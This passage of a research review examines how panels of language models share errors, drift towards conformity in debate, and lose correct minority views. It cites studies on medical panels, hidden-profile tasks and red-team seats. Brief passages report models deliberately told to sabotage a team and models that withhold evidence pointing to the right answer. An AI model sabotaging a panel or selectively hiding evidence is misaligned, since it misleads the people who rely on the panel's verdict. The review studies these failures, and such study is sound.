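These figures measure how much the models' opinions varied, not whether the models shared a mistake or agreed on a sensible reading. They also can't be compared with Kohli's 2.2 votes, because sixteen texts about the same patient, in the same format and language, will resemble one another even if the models that wrote them disagree on what matters. The choice of therapy is easier to interpret. On average, about 69% of the models chose the same therapy from a list of ten. Cases written to allow several readings produced no more variety than the others. The models may have missed the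 ambiguity, the measure may not have detected it, or the cases may have been less ambiguous than their author intended.

This convergence is a problem for a panel that is supposed to suggest alternatives, even if none of the models is wrong. Sixteen models may offer a therapist little more choice than one model asked several times.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models still fail on the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, all 67 models got the same 17 wrong (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so the pairwise figures understated how often the whole group failed. Voting can't recover an answer that none of the models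 gave, so any voting panel of these models could reach at most 94.8% accuracy on this set. Seventeen problems is a small number, and grading errors could account for some of them.

Multiple-choice tests may hide some of these joint failures, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it. When Chen had models write out answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from options, all of them failed on the same 12.7% of the questions. A reviewer looking for a bug also has to find the answer without a list of options.

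The most recent comparison, *FinGREAT* (2026), is a benchmark of financial documents that covers models released in the autumn. In it, 44 models classified the same 483 passages. The two most accurate proprietary models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each got 35 wrong, and 27 of those were the same passages. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be between two and three. The correlation between their errors (phi) is 0.75, so together they count as 1.1 effective votes.

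Fable and Astra failed on 43 passages between them, and both failed on 27 of those (63%). Two leading Qwen models shared 64% of their failures, so on this task the best models from two rival developers overlapped about as much as two models from one family. Ambiguous passages may explain some of the overlap, but all 44 models failed on only two passages, so at least 25 of the 27 shared failures were on passages that some other model classified correctly.

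### How much mixing families buys

Models from the same family tend to share more errors than models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the difference for 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. The table compares their result with the others. The last two columns give the largest number of effective votes that any panel with that correlation could reach.

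| Study and task | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Ceiling, same family | Ceiling, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product claims | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

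Mixing families raises the ceiling by about one vote at most, and by 0.3 or less in three of the five rows. The gap is large in the product study because its panel had only one model from each family, so the "same family" figure compares a model with itself under a reworded prompt. The gap therefore shows the benefit of adding any different model, even one from the same developer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič separated these two effects in their numerical estimation task. On one of their four data sets, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. In that experiment, replacing a copy with a different model helped considerably, but models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

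When Kohli reduced the panel to the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all made up of models from different families: Claude and Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, and Mistral and DeepSeek.

A lower correlation is also only part of what a team needs, because two reviewers with less similar errors may simply make more of them. If the reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the flaws, and phi is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

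p₁ × p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of flaws. With the correlations from the product study, two reviews by the same model would both miss 12.5% of flaws, and two reviews by models from different families would both miss 9.4%. Two independent reviewers would both miss 4%. If one model in the mixed pair missed 30% of flaws instead of 20%, the pair would both miss 12.2%, and nearly all of the benefit of mixing families would be lost. Two reviews by a single model that misses only 15% of flaws would both miss 9.0%, slightly better than the original mixed pair.

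Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models and task mattered far more than whether the models shared a developer.

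Mixing models may help more when reviewers look for faults than when they vote on an answer, because one reviewer can find faults that another missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one with a review by a model from another developer raised this to 56.7%.

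That is a large gain for the same number of reviews, but it may reflect the second model's skill more than its difference from the first. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, and a cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude when each reviewed alone. Song also could not verify the original records of the Claude reviews. A team choosing a second reviewer would learn more by testing candidates on known flaws and counting how many they catch that the first reviewer missed than by checking who made each model.

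## How discussion makes models agree

The models in these comparisons never saw one another's answers, but their errors still overlapped. Discussion might reduce those errors, because one model can point out another's mistakes. It might also make the models more alike, through conformity.

### A debate round and its control

Most experiments on discussion use a form of multi-agent debate that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023. In round 0, each model answers the question alone. In each later round, every model receives the question and both its own and its peers' previous responses, including their reasoning, and answers again. All the models update at the same time. After the last round, a majority vote picks the group's answer.

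A model that changes its answer in round 1 may not have been influenced by its peers, because models often change their answers when asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using GPT-4o on 198 graduate-level science questions. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt gave it its earlier answer and told it to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt told it to reconsider.

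A fair test therefore needs a reflection control, in which the same models answer the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses. Any difference between debate and reflection is due to the peers' responses. If debate were compared with one model's first answer, the measured effect of discussion would also include the benefits of a second try and a vote.

### Slightly better accuracy, more wrong unanimity

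Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates with this control on three small open-weight models, using three copies of one model in each debate. Their 2,400 questions, 1,700 of which have a target answer, cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and requests that a model should either answer or refuse. The main debates lasted three rounds after the initial answers.

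| Model | Accuracy: debate minus first vote | Wrong unanimity: debate minus reflection | Effective votes after debate | Effective votes after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points | +7.4 points | 1.07 | 1.62 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points | 1.07 | 1.27 |

Debate was at most about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers, and Llama's gain could be chance. Llama's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions. These figures exclude questions on which any copy gave an unreadable answer. Including them would raise debate's advantage to about three points, but only because unreadable answers count as wrong and were most common in round 0.

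The rise in wrong unanimity is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the panel. After debate, Qwen's majority vote was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and all three copies gave the same wrong answer on 9.8%. So about nine in ten of the panel's mistakes came with no dissenting vote to warn the user. For Llama, the figures were 22.2% and 19.2%.

Most of the agreement came from the minority joining the majority. When the copies started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. This helps explain why accuracy barely changed, since a vote without the debate would have picked the same answer. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen's copies all ended on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate and 54% after reflection. For Llama, the rates were 76% and 43%.

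Batra and colleagues also ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Copies of one model have little independence to begin with, and debate removes most of it. On questions where the copies had disagreed at the start, three debaters counted as 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes by the end, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. By then, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. The gap in effective votes is smaller on the full set of questions with target answers, as the table shows.

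### Answers settled before the reasoning

The researchers also tested when a model settles on its new answer. They made each copy answer right after it read the round's messages, before it could write any reasoning. Among answers that changed during debate, this immediate answer matched the final one 65.4% of the time for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. Among those that changed during reflection, the rates were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. A debater therefore often writes its explanation for switching after it has chosen, so the explanation is weak evidence that the model worked through the problem again.

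The models could still be responding to arguments, since someone who has just read a sound proof may also know the answer before explaining it. In another test, Batra and colleagues gave Qwen either its peers' answers without the reasoning or the reasoning without the final answers. The reasoning shifted Qwen's preference about twice as far as the answers did. How a peer was described also mattered, and all three models gave more weight to a good track record than to a professorship.

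The study covers only small models, one set of English questions and one form of debate among three copies of the same model. Batra and colleagues do not claim that the effects would be the same size in other settings, and larger models or mixed panels might behave differently.

### Instability, correction and conformity

Hao and colleagues separated the changes of answer that peers cause from those that would have happened anyway. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the analysis covers 1,040 questions on which they disagreed. Each copy answered each of these questions again, giving 5,200 cases, under three separate conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

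In 37% of cases, the copy changed its answer without seeing any peers' answers, which is instability. In 29.3% of the 3,277 cases where it kept its answer on its own, the copy switched to a peer's answer when shown the peers' answers without reasons. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, so conformity helped slightly more often than it hurt.

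In another 487 cases, the copy switched only after it read the peers' reasoning. These switches produced 146 corrections and 166 new errors, so the reasoning was no more likely to correct an answer than to introduce an error.

The rates vary widely between models. On the questions where its own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without seeing peers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Of the answers that stayed the same, DeepSeek-V4-Flash then switched 22% to a peer's answer, and Qwen3-Plus switched 39%. These conformity rates probably include some changes that peers didn't cause, because a model that kept its answer once might have changed it on another try.

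Whether peers help depends heavily on how many of them are right. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o saw four invented peer answers to each of 250 questions it had answered wrongly. It reached the correct answer 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the real groups, nearly half of the copies that were wrong and stable had no correct peer, and only 11% faced a correct majority. Discussion is therefore least likely to help when the models share an error.

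The gains and losses cancelled out in the group's final answer. The majority vote was right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions at first, and on 77.35% after either reflection or debate, in which the models fully exchanged their reasoning. Compared with reflection, debate fixed 107 group answers and spoiled another 107, and it used 57% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

Ideally, a panel would keep the corrections and block the new errors. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that this is difficult because a change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that blocks only harmful changes has to identify which original answers were right. Hu tested how well signals such as a model's stated confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89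 across six model families.

Hao and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to reduce conformity. They predicted which copies were most likely to follow their peers and prompted the top 20% to think independently. Those copies made fewer harmful switches but also appeared to make fewer helpful ones, and the researchers detected no gain in accuracy. Hu's argument applies only to signals the model already has, so new evidence, such as a test result, could still help.

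### Does debate beat a vote?

Du and colleagues reported that debate made models more accurate on mathematics and factual questions. Later experiments have often confirmed that debate does better than a single answer, but this doesn't show that the discussion caused the improvement.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) show that the apparent benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. On hard arithmetic word problems, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B answering once was right 25.6% of the time, and ten copies that debated were right 58.8% of the time. The figure was 61.0% for ten copies that revised their answers independently, and 63.2% for copies that read reasoning about unrelated problems. Revision and voting therefore account for the whole improvement, without any useful exchange between the copies.

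The researchers tested three models on two sets of questions. Debate scored below reflection in all six combinations, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. However, each copy saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, so fuller arguments might have helped more.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a majority vote on the models' first answers, using five copies of one model and seven sets of questions. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. Voting's lead came from one set of simple arithmetic problems, on which it scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, voting led by more than two percentage points even with the arithmetic problems excluded. On this evidence,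 debate sometimes matches voting and sometimes does much worse.

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect no gain from discussion on average. They represent a model's belief as a count for each possible answer, and the model gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. Each peer answer the model sees adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose every copy starts with ten tallies, six for the correct answer, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If a copy then sees five answers, three will be correct on average, bringing its tallies for the correct answer to an average of nine out of fifteen, which is still 60%. The share may go up or down in any particular debate. But if all the copies see the same five answers, they add the same tallies, so their beliefs become more alike and they agree more without becoming more accurate on average.

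The weak point of this proof is that every answer, right or wrong, adds one tally, however good the argument behind it. Debate is supposed to work because sound arguments persuade more than unsound ones. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, models corrected errors more readily than they gave up right answers when peer support was similar in both cases. But false arguments were persuasive too. On 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, it adopted a peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87.0% of the time when it also saw a plausible false argument.

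Debate may help more when models can check each step of an argument. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of three models logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies, or may do either. The models discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. On puzzles with four characters, the group's solution was completely correct 17.3% of the time before debate and 69.3% afterwards. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

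Voting alone can't explain these gains, because the "before" figures already come from a majority vote. But the comparison doesn't test whether models improve by reconsidering their answers without discussion, and working through a puzzle one character at a time might help a lone model just as much. A stronger model also broke ties in the final vote, but this can't explain why the individual models improved.

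Model strength made the biggest difference in these debates, and mixing different strong models brought a smaller gain. When a majority of the team was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did 3.6% of the time. This suggests results from small models may understate what debate can do for strong ones, at least on problems where models can check answers by reasoning.

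### Agreement in words and in answers

Newer models can express a lot of agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 political and social survey questions with no correct answer. Each group had two or three members, drawn from three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. At each turn, a model replied to a peer, rated how much it agreed with the peer's message, and gave its current answer to the question.

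The instructions for each turn set a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model judged that the text of the replies mostly matched these ratings. Yet in the two-member debates, models changed their answers in only 4% to 5% of turns. Across all the debates, a model's last answer was the same as its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

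Qian also secretly instructed one member of a pair to oppose the other. The other member leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%, but changed its answer only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. One of the two open-weight models became less committed to its earlier reasoning after a peer objected, but kept its answer.

These results seem to conflict with those of Batra and colleagues, whose debaters nearly always converged when they started out divided. Much of the difference may come from how much the models disagreed at the start. With no instruction about tone, Qian's models strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of their peers' messages, so they often had little reason to change. Qian's models were also newer, and the questions were matters of opinion. The study can't show which of these differences matters most.

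Models rarely changed their answers, and when they did, it was usually after a real concession. When a peer had leaned towards disagreement and the model strongly agreed with the peer's reply, the model changed its answer every time in groups of models from a single family, and 55% of the time in mixed groups. There were only 16 to 20 such cases for each type of group. In one example, the peer had pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which the model had not considered. Qian suggests giving the members different information or tools so that they can learn from each other, but has not tested this directly.

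### How a slight bias becomes a consensus

A group can also reach a consensus that is more biased than its members were at the start. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others. In the simplest version, a large group of identical agents chooses between two options, and its average opinion m runs from −1 (all choose one) to +1 (all choose the other). The average in the next round is

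m(t + 1) = tanh[β × (J × m(t) + h)],

where J is the strength of conformity, h is each agent's own bias and β is larger when the agents choose less randomly. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1.

The outcome depends on whether β × J is above or below 1. Suppose β × h is 0.05, a bias that would split agents about 52.5% to 47.5% if they ignored each other. If β × J is 0.5, the group settles at about 55% to 45%. If β × J is 1.5, it settles at about 94% to 6%. In small groups the change is more gradual as β × J passes 1, but strong conformity can still turn a slight preference into near-unanimity.

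Okawa tested this on tasks such as choosing investments. When ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discussed which shares to buy, their choices drifted towards American companies. The drift was strongest at low temperature, which makes a model's output less random. At that setting, a biased consensus formed within one or two rounds. Okawa also found that mixed groups are less prone to collective bias than groups of identical agents, because their agents do not all shift towards the same option at once.

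Conformity isn't always the main reason models agree. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed identical agents on a grid, where each saw the yes-or-no answers of its four neighbours. In the models tested, agreement came much more from the agents' own bias than from their neighbours' influence, so these agents would largely agree even if they were kept apart.

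Mixing models does not guarantee accuracy. In Hu's tests on questions about common misconceptions, mixed groups scored between 60% and 66%, while their best members scored between 71% and 77% alone. This is compatible with Okawa's result, because a mixed group may resist one model's bias and still be less accurate than its best member.

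## Correct objections that are withheld or outvoted

Hu's mixed groups were less accurate than their best members working alone, so debate must have made them lose some right answers. A panel can lose a right answer because the member who has it keeps quiet, or because that member speaks up and the others don't follow. Encouraging members to speak may help in the first case, but not when the panel has already heard and dismissed the objection.

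### The hidden-profile task

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task to study this problem. The members of a group share some evidence, and each member also has evidence that the others have not seen. The shared evidence favours a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling their private evidence. Groups of people often fail because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows and look for support for their first preference.

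In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a language model choose between two job candidates. The evidence consists of positive findings that count equally, and the better candidate is the one with more of them. Every member reads a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary member also holds one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so the evidence it has favours the weaker candidate four to three. But five ordinary members together have eleven findings for the stronger candidate and eight for the weaker. In some tasks, one to three members hold extra findings and can get the answer right alone.

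The members answer alone and then discuss for three rounds. In each round, a member recommends a candidate and may reveal one private finding. If an ordinary member learns of just two more findings for the stronger candidate, the findings it knows favour the right answer by five to four.

Recent models still do poorly on such tasks. In *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) report that Anthropic gave one to groups of four agents, and most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at pooling the evidence rather than at reasoning from it. The exception was Mythos 5, which was right about 85% of the time, and Azhar and Warren could not explain why.

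### When a correct minority grows

Mansuri and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of when a group can recover from a wrong majority. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the public answers of its peers. The outcome depends on three rates:

- The withholding rate, c, is the chance that an agent publicly gives the majority's answer when its private answer is different.
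- The internalization rate, a, is the chance that an agent that has withheld its answer also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- The net correction rate, γ, measures how much more often agents reconsider their way to the right answer than away from it. It equals ρ × (2r − 1), where ρ is the chance that an agent reconsiders when all its peers openly disagree with it, and r is the chance that it then settles on the right answer.

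Suppose all but 100 agents in a very large group are wrong, ρ is 1, and r is 0.8, so γ is 0.6. If c is 0.4, 60 of the 100 say what they think. Their dissent persuades 48 wrong agents of the right answer, but 12 of the 60 reconsider and end up wrong, for a net gain of 36. The other 40 give the majority's answer, and if a is 0.5, 20 of them come to hold it privately. The correct minority therefore grows from 100 to 116.

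If c is 0.7, only 30 speak up, and the net gain is 18. Of the 70 who go along with the majority, 35 adopt its answer, and the minority shrinks to 83. (Both results ignore a delay of one round before peers react, which affects the speed of the change but not its direction.)

In general, each correct agent adds (1 − c) × γ to the minority and costs it c × a. The minority grows when the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when c is below

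c* = γ / (γ + a).

Here c* is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. If agents never internalize the majority's answer, c* is 1, so silence alone cannot keep a group in error as long as some agents speak. If reconsidering leads to the right answer no more often than to the wrong one, no amount of openness will help.

The threshold concerns whether a group can recover from a nearly unanimous error. A group above it can still reach the right answer if enough members start with it. The formula also requires each agent to see at least three peers, because a majority can't outvote a lone dissenter when there is only one other agent.

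### Private answers and honest instructions

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for two answers in every round, a public recommendation and a private answer. They requested the private answer separately, supplying the same information and telling the agent that nobody on the panel would see its reply. They treat this answer as a measurement and do not claim that it is what the model believes.

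They count a round as withholding when an agent privately opposed the majority in its last answer but publicly agrees with it in its new one. This includes rounds in which new evidence or a peer's answer changed the agent's mind. The estimated c therefore measures how often agents switch to the majority's answer for any reason, not just how often they conceal disagreement.

The researchers tested nine models under three conditions. In the honest condition, they told every member to state its own answer even if everyone else disagreed, and said that a correct lone dissent was worth more than agreement. In the cohesive condition, they told members to avoid friction and defer to the group unless they were certain it was wrong. In the third condition, they gave no such guidance. Each instruction applied to the whole panel, whereas a red-team role applies to one seat.

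Agents withheld least under the honest instruction and most under the cohesive one. The further c was above c*, the less discussion improved on the initial majority vote. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench, a separate set of hidden-profile tasks, and on a set of medical diagnoses, but it was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. On MuSiQue, the estimated c* was zero in every setting, yet teams still gained from discussion, so the threshold is better for ranking teams than for predicting which will fail.

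The seven models that reason before answering voiced more dissent than the other two, but they stayed above the threshold under all three instructions. Their c* was very low because they readily internalized the majority's answer. The researchers then switched reasoning off in five of these models and set it to the minimum in a sixth. All six gained more from discussion than they had before the change.

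Another experiment replaced each agent's public answer with its private one. Of the four models tested, only GPT-4o-mini, one of the two without built-in reasoning, gained more from discussion with this change. The other three already gave the same answer in public and in private, so there was little hidden disagreement to disclose. When their dissenters changed their public answers, they had usually changed their private ones too.

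Disclosing an answer is also different from disclosing the evidence for it. The reasoning models tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini more often disclosed enough evidence to settle the question, and it gained more from discussion even though it used that evidence less well. The mathematical model does not include shared evidence, and it underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong start. Mansuri and colleagues found that teams recovered when members revealed private clues. Requiring models to disclose evidence might therefore help more than asking them for honest opinions, although the study did not test such a requirement.

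Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tried to discourage conformity in a more realistic setting. Panels of up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. The models' scores moved together through the authors' rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision, and their shared errors persisted. Mueller tested six remedies, including more varied models, prompts against conformity and pointers to weaknesses the panel had missed. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Even with their reviews pooled, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. In those cases no model had the correct objection, so even an honest discussion could not have brought it out.

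### Correct minorities in medical panels

Researchers design hidden-profile tasks to mislead, so failures on them don't show how often panels lose correct answers on ordinary questions. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in six systems whose agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and settle on one answer. The audit covered 14,400 runs on six sets of medical questions, three of which include images.

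The researchers first read 720 discussion logs and listed ten kinds of failure. An AI auditor then checked every run for these failures at fixed steps, without interfering in the discussion. Medical experts reviewed 400 of the auditor's verdicts. They rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had reported and found 6 failures among the 200 cases it had cleared. The rates below could therefore be too high or too low because of the auditor's mistakes.

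In 5.1% of cases, a minority gave the right answer and the system kept the majority's wrong one. Most cases had no correct minority, so this figure understates the risk that a correct minority will be overruled, but the study doesn't report how often correct minorities prevailed. The rate was just under 4% when the systems combined the agents' views in the first round, and between 17% and 19% in the second and third. Extra discussion may not have caused the increase, because the cases that reach later rounds are probably more disputed.

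In one of these cases, the agent in the radiologist's role noticed on a brain scan that the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces) were enlarged. Two other agents read them as normal, and the system kept their answer. A rule that lets one objection block approval would have stopped this error, though such rules also cause more false alarms.

Always trusting the specialist would not be safe either. In 28.8% of cases, the auditor found that a system had relied on an agent's role instead of checking the evidence. In one case involving a pelvic scan, two specialists kept to one answer, but the system followed the agent labelled as the radiologist. The label comes from a prompt and may add little knowledge. In 42.7% of cases, an agent failed to show the specialist reasoning its role called for.

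A panel can also abandon a correct answer without a vote. In a case about a tissue image, one agent first chose the correct option but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The others built on this false description, and the panel agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. In another case, three agents chose the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The system's summary described these differences as a matter of terminology, which hid a disagreement that a doctor would have wanted to see.

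### How votes change between rounds

A dissenter may come round to the majority because the panel fixed the problem, rather than because the dissenter gave in. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) recorded votes in a process where either can happen. One model plays up to five medical specialists, who each write an independent opinion on a difficult published case. The model combines these opinions into a report, and each specialist votes to accept it or to reject it with a critique. A moderator, played by the same model, considers the objections and may revise the report before the next vote. From the second round on, the specialists also see one another's latest reviews.

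Bokov and colleagues ran eight models on 190 cases with two report formats, for a total of 3,040 panels. The first draft was accepted unanimously in 39.6% of the panels, and 97.8% reached unanimity within five rounds. The table shows how often specialists changed their votes in panels that went on to another round.

| Rounds | "No" votes that became "yes" | "Yes" votes that became "no" |
|---|---|---|
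| 1 to 2 | 83.1% | 7.4% |
| 2 to 3 | 79.9% | 18.5% |
| 3 to 4 | 66.0% | 29.7% |
| 4 to 5 | 62.4% | 17.9% |

Most objectors dropped their opposition after a single revision. The table doesn't show whether the revision resolved their objections or they conformed. To find out, the researchers would need a control in which specialists vote again on an unchanged report, like the reflection control in debate experiments.

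Some evidence suggests the editing was good. An AI judge, calibrated against doctors' ratings, scored the final reports higher than the lead specialist's first opinion on all five criteria it applied to both. But combining several opinions might have improved the reports even without a vote.

The first votes also depended heavily on the model. Every specialist played by Qwen3.5-27B rejected the first draft in every case, yet about 98% of its panels ended in consensus. GPT-5.6-Sol's panels unanimously accepted about 80% of their first drafts. If a reviewer rejects every first draft, its vote can't help distinguish bad drafts from good ones, although the critique that comes with the vote may still be useful.

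### Experts averaged with non-experts

A panel may consider a correct objection and still only partly adopt it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with teams of four models that discussed a problem for four rounds. In one exercise, each team ranked 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the Moon, and the researchers compared its ranking with NASA's. One member, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about every item.

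The teams' error was 79% larger than the expert's own when the other members didn't know who the expert was and 82% larger when they did, so the problem wasn't a failure to identify the expert. In one discussion, a member wanted to move a heating unit up the list. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in suits that control their own temperature. Another member said both had a point and proposed a position in between.

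On this exercise and one of two others, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises and better when they deferred to the expert. These are correlations, so they don't prove that compromise caused the errors. Teams also fell further behind their expert as team size increased from two to eight, perhaps because each added member pulled the compromise further from the expert's view.

Those exercises used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Some of these teams included much stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In these tests, the expert on each question was a member that had answered it correctly alone, if any had, so the expert could change between questions.

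| Benchmark | Team accuracy, expert not named | Team accuracy, expert named | At least one member right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 85.0% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| MATH-500 | 67.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.0% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| SimpleQA | 50.0% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 35.0% | 46.5% |

Without a named expert, the teams' scores were 8.1% to 37.6% lower than those in the last column. Naming the expert closed between a third and just over half of the gap. On these benchmarks, much of the loss came from not knowing whom to trust, and the rest from not trusting the expert enough. The last column is a demanding standard because it counts every question that any member answered correctly, including lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

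One advantage of compromise is that it limits the damage a bad member can do. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results got only slightly worse. The researchers suggest that averaging weakens bad advice as well as good. If so, a panel that learns to defer to a confident expert may also become easier for a confident saboteur to mislead.

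### Ideas that only one model raises

Many panels have one model merge the members' answers into a single text, without a vote or negotiation. In *LLM councils show groupthink*, an article on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan (2026) tested what gets lost in the merger. Three models answered eight strategy problems and eight writing tasks. Krishnan used another model to split their answers into separate ideas and group those that meant the same thing. Two judges then picked out the useful and non-obvious ideas without knowing which model had produced them or whether the merged text had kept them.

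When a fourth model blended the three answers, the final text kept only 22% of the good ideas that a single model had raised. When the models reviewed one another's answers before a chair wrote the final version, it kept 24%. The second method kept about a third of the good ideas that more than one model had raised, so agreement seems to have improved an idea's chance of being kept. One dropped idea for recovering lost customer data was to have users confirm doubtful details the next time they logged in.

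Picking one of the three answers at random would keep about a third of the single-model ideas on average, more than either council kept. In Krishnan's test, a model that chose the best answer and left it unedited kept 37%. Some of the councils' cuts may still have been sensible, since a text that merges three answers can't include everything.

The comparison with shared ideas is less reliable. The model that picked one answer kept only 24% of them, which is odd, because an idea found in two of the three answers should be more likely to appear in the chosen one. Krishnan warns that there were few shared ideas, so this result and the apparent advantage of agreement could both be flukes.

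A merged review could drop a fault that only one reviewer notices, just as easily as an idea that only one model proposes can be lost. Star Chamber avoids this by keeping such findings in its report.

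## Giving one model the job of disagreeing

Keeping lone findings in the report helps only if at least one panel member finds something. A red-team seat, which requires one member to look for errors, is meant to make that more likely. Adding this seat involves four choices, and a bad choice can make the seat useless.

Designers can tell the dissenting model to take a position, such as arguing against the panel's answer, or to produce something specific, such as a line of code that proves the answer wrong. They can show it only the item and the answer, or also the reasoning behind the answer, which gives it more to attack but may also persuade it. The dissenting model can be another copy of the panel's main model, a stronger model, or a model from a different family. Its objection may go into the report as a note, count as one vote, require a response, or block approval.

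### Dissent in human groups

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked college students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each group had seven to nine members, and Asch had coached all but one to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. People who make these comparisons alone get fewer than 1% wrong, but the 123 students who faced a unanimous wrong majority accepted its answer 36.8% of the time.

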